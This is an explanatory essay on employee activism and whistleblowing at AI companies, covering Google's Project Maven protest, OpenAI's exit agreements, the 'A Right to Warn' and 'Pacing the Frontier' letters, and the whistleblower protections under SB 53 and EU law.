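In September 2017 Google quietly won work on Project Maven, the US military's first major attempt to use technology companies' AI. The military's 1,100 drones recorded more images than its analysts could examine, and Google was to supply software to help them. The Intercept (2018) reports that the aim was to improve the targeting of air strikes against the Islamic State. Google executives played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

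Journalists revealed Google's Maven contract in March 2018, and in April about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces their demands. They wanted Google to cancel Maven and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They objected on moral grounds and warned that the work would make it harder for Google to compete for talent. About a dozen people resigned over Maven, and more than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018).

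On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract. Google kept working on Maven until March 2019, so the signatories did not get the cancellation they wanted. A week after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. But it said it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. These limits were much narrower than a ban on warfare technology. Google could have argued that they allowed Maven, since software that finds objects in drone images doesn't injure anyone by itself.

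The protest very probably caused Google's decision. Google had wanted the contract in September, and the main change by June was that its staff and the public knew about it. The protest had much less effect on Maven itself, because the Pentagon replaced Google with other contractors, including Palantir, just as a company can replace a researcher.

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making it, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Staff had won the policy in 2018, but Google could still rewrite it on its own.

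In April 2026 Google agreed that the US military could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, a number that later rose to about 1,000. Google went ahead and told staff it was proud to work with the military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports current and former employees' views on why they had lost influence. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs across the industry. She also said Google had made organising harder after Maven by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know the contract existed.

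Refusing also put more of Google's business at risk in 2026 than in 2018, when it gave up one contract. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products, an order that Anthropic is challenging in court. If Google had refused too, it might have lost every customer that works for the military.

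Under the new contract, Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. They thought OpenAI's contract was somewhat stricter. OpenAI had faced a much bigger reaction, in which customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff seem to have more influence when customers are angry too.

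### OpenAI's exit agreements and *A Right to Warn*

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to be sure of keeping their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. They could not admit that the agreement existed, according to a report by the news site Vox quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Some had only a week to decide whether to sign. A researcher who had left because of safety concerns could lose a large part of several years' pay by warning the public.

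After Vox's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo notes that Vox then obtained company documents containing such provisions, some of which Altman had reportedly signed. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. CNBC reports that OpenAI also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing bans, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the change freed a majority of former staff.

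*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out on 4 June, twelve days later, so it can't have caused the change. Employees who complained and journalists who published the documents had already achieved that. The letter's signatories wanted every frontier company to accept four principles:

1. The company won't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity that people have earned.
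2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with the same bodies openly, or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

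The principles treat trade secrets and confidential information differently. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains that a trade secret would help another organisation copy the system. Confidential information is anything the company has not made public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give it no commercial advantage. An email in which a manager dismisses a safety warning would be confidential but not a trade secret, because it would not help a competitor build a model.

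Eight of the 13 signatories had already left their companies. Of the five current employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name and the four at OpenAI signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which probably brought it more attention than 13 mostly unknown people could have attracted.

According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that rigorous debate is crucial and that it would continue to engage with governments and civil society, which committed it to nothing. The principles might have helped Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him in autumn 2026 over how he communicated with METR. If OpenAI had promised to let staff take concerns about risk to an independent organisation, it would have had to show that he revealed trade secrets, whereas under its own rules it only had to say that he had mishandled sensitive information.

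The change to the exit agreements has been more useful. Former employees criticised OpenAI in a court brief in April 2025, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew about OpenAI's practices. Altman has denied knowing about the equity provision, and Markov's declaration doesn't settle the matter. But a year earlier, someone in Markov's position might have risked their equity by making such a declaration.

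### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026 a much larger group wrote to the US government instead of their employers. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,386 by 19 September. They warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. Because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

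The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman and Jan Leike, who had both worked on RLHF, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request as companies. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and that Google had not yet replied.

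Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that careful wording allowed such a broad range of people to sign. The organisers asked for tools to use later, not for a slowdown now. They wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and did not describe the full extent of what could go wrong. Signatories could therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do next.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes reservations that some signatories added to their names. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for pacing research should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The 1,386 signatures are good evidence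 that many insiders expect a dangerous acceleration, but they don't show how many would accept a slower pace at their own company.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also endorse *Pacing the Frontier* without changing anything, because the government would have to act first. In 2018, by contrast, Google's staff asked the company to give up revenue. A public endorsement may still make it embarrassing for OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against such tools later.

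### From September to December 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the staff letter. On 12 September he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
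2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would admit them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

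Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company that is ahead has less to lose from a slowdown, especially if its competitors have to slow down too. That is a good reason for someone else to choose the evaluators and set the limits, even if Amodei is sincere.

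President Trump, whose government the staff had asked for help, rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". China's government was also hostile, calling Amodei's proposal a Cold War playbook because he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) answers the worry that slowing down would mean losing to China. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI systems do more of the research, computing power increasingly takes the place of researchers, so a country with that advantage could slow down and later speed up faster than its rival. The argument is weaker if China pools its processors while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls fail.

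Others have begun designing the tools that the signatories asked for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) outlines a plan in which companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. Companies would then move some of that power from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety. In one example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent disaster, so governments would have to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

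In November, OpenAI proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. It published figures for how the perplexity of its models has changed over time and asked other companies to do the same, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. A model that has narrowed the next word down to eight equally likely choices has a perplexity of 8, and a better model might narrow it down to six. For now, the figures only show how fast the models are improving. If companies agreed on a limit to that speed, outsiders could use such figures to check whether anyone was exceeding it.

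Later that month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed an American law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and broader powers to pace development. States could go further, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both of these conditions. But he objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence so that it can set a good example on the way, which he says encourages others to race too.

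Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had let in at least some form of embedded evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models in November. Companies develop models for months before releasing them, so a company could have slowed down and still released one that month. But no company has published figures showing that it has slowed.

### Did *Pacing the Frontier* cause any of this?

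OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face about a week before the staff letter came out, and the attack alone could explain why the companies began to talk about slowing down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei attributed his change of mind to the attack and to AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors. He did not cite the letter, and since he had signed it himself, it was hardly pressure from below. Altman said in an interview on the day the letter appeared that AI development might need pacing, so he had probably reached that view already. The companies have mainly delivered embedded evaluators, which the signatories had not asked for.

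Even so, the letter may have influenced how the companies responded. Both improved their security, as a company normally would after a break-in. They also chose to start discussing a slower pace for the whole industry, and to describe it in the words their staff had used in July.

Schulman signed because he thought the statement would help to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, no company can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors. A manager who privately favours a slower pace will say nothing if competitors seem eager to race, but has less reason to keep quiet after seeing their chief scientists among the signatories.

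Some kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Dated drafts.** If Anthropic was already planning to admit evaluators before the staff letter circulated, the letter did not give it the idea. The organisers' own drafts would show whether they began before the attack or because of it.
- **Differences between companies.** Every company learned of the attack on Hugging Face, but the share of staff who signed must have varied. If companies with more signatories made stronger commitments, the letter gains credit. Anthropic and OpenAI can't settle this, because both had many signatories and also incidents of their own. A company with many signatories and no incident would be more informative.
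- **Records of what managers feared.** Minutes or emails might show whether they worried about resignations and recruitment, or only about another break-in.

Amodei's second essay gives a reason to think such worries matter. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the practice only to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. But if companies respond to a few people they failed to hire, they would probably notice hundreds of their own staff signing a letter.

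The evidence so far suggests that the incidents were the main cause. The letter probably made it easier for executives to talk publicly about a slower pace, but none of the companies' decisions was as clearly a result of it as Google's withdrawal from Maven was of the 2018 protest.

### Why it is safer to sign together

Signing a letter is less risky when many others sign it. If an employer were to dismiss ten signatories, each would have a one in two chance of losing their job if 20 had signed, but less than a one per cent chance if 1,134 had. Dismissing all 1,134 would be ruinous, because the employer could not replace so many specialists at once. If it dismissed only ten, it would have to explain why the others could stay. Members of a large group also look less eccentric to future employers.

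Staff letters are hard to start because few people want to be among the first to sign. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of situation in 1978. In a group of five colleagues who all agree with a letter, one might sign whatever happens, while the others wait for one, two, three and four signatures respectively. All five end up signing. But if the colleague who was waiting for one signature decides to wait for two, only the first person signs, although the group's opinions haven't changed. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing them only when there are enough.

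A large number of names protects the people who sign a letter better than it persuades their managers. *A Right to Warn* had only 13 signatories, and six of them stayed anonymous. An engineer at Anthropic who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had little to fear because the chief executive had also signed, but that safety required a request mild enough for chief executives to accept. In 2026, Google's staff made a demand that their managers opposed, and the contract went ahead even though about 1,000 people signed.

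A staff letter protects some people less than others. An employer can identify the organisers and find another reason to dismiss them. A foreign employee who loses a job may also lose a visa, so even a small chance of dismissal is a serious risk. As a doctoral student, Ines could not have signed a letter for company employees, but she could sign one like the academics' petition against Maven. Her supervisor would be less likely to object if some of his own colleagues had signed.

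### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, usually to an authority, so signing a public letter mostly falls under other rules. US labour law protects employees, other than managers, who act together over their own working conditions. That would probably cover a letter about exit agreements, but less clearly one about drones or the pace of AI. California also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may well include petitioning the government.

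For people who report a danger, the most relevant American law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They may not punish or gag a covered employee who reports one of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
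- a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If they are punished and go to court, they need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person monthly on their report.

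SB 53 provides part of what *A Right to Warn* asked for but leaves out a great deal. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most engineers. They do not protect people who go to a newspaper or to an independent evaluator such as METR. They would not have helped Google's staff either, because a lawful military contract does not breach SB 53 and, in most cases, is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only if they report something they reasonably believe violates the law.

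No federal law appears to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025, and in November 2026 Amodei was still discussing what a federal law on AI safety should contain. Some general laws can help, such as the federal protection for staff of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public on 19 November. This protection should then cover staff who report that the company has misled investors about safety, but it would not cover those who report a danger that the company had honestly disclosed.

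The European Union protects more people. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects former employees, contractors and job applicants as well as current staff. They can go to the authorities directly, and to the public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the directive covers breaches of the law, not every serious risk, and it probably gives little protection to someone who works in California for an American company.

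If Marek works in California, SB 53 probably doesn't cover him, because he manages engineers who train models and has no responsibility for safety incidents. It might cover him if he transferred to his company's safety team. Until then, he could sign a public letter at fairly low risk, as long as it revealed nothing confidential. He would need a lawyer before showing an internal document to anyone outside the company.
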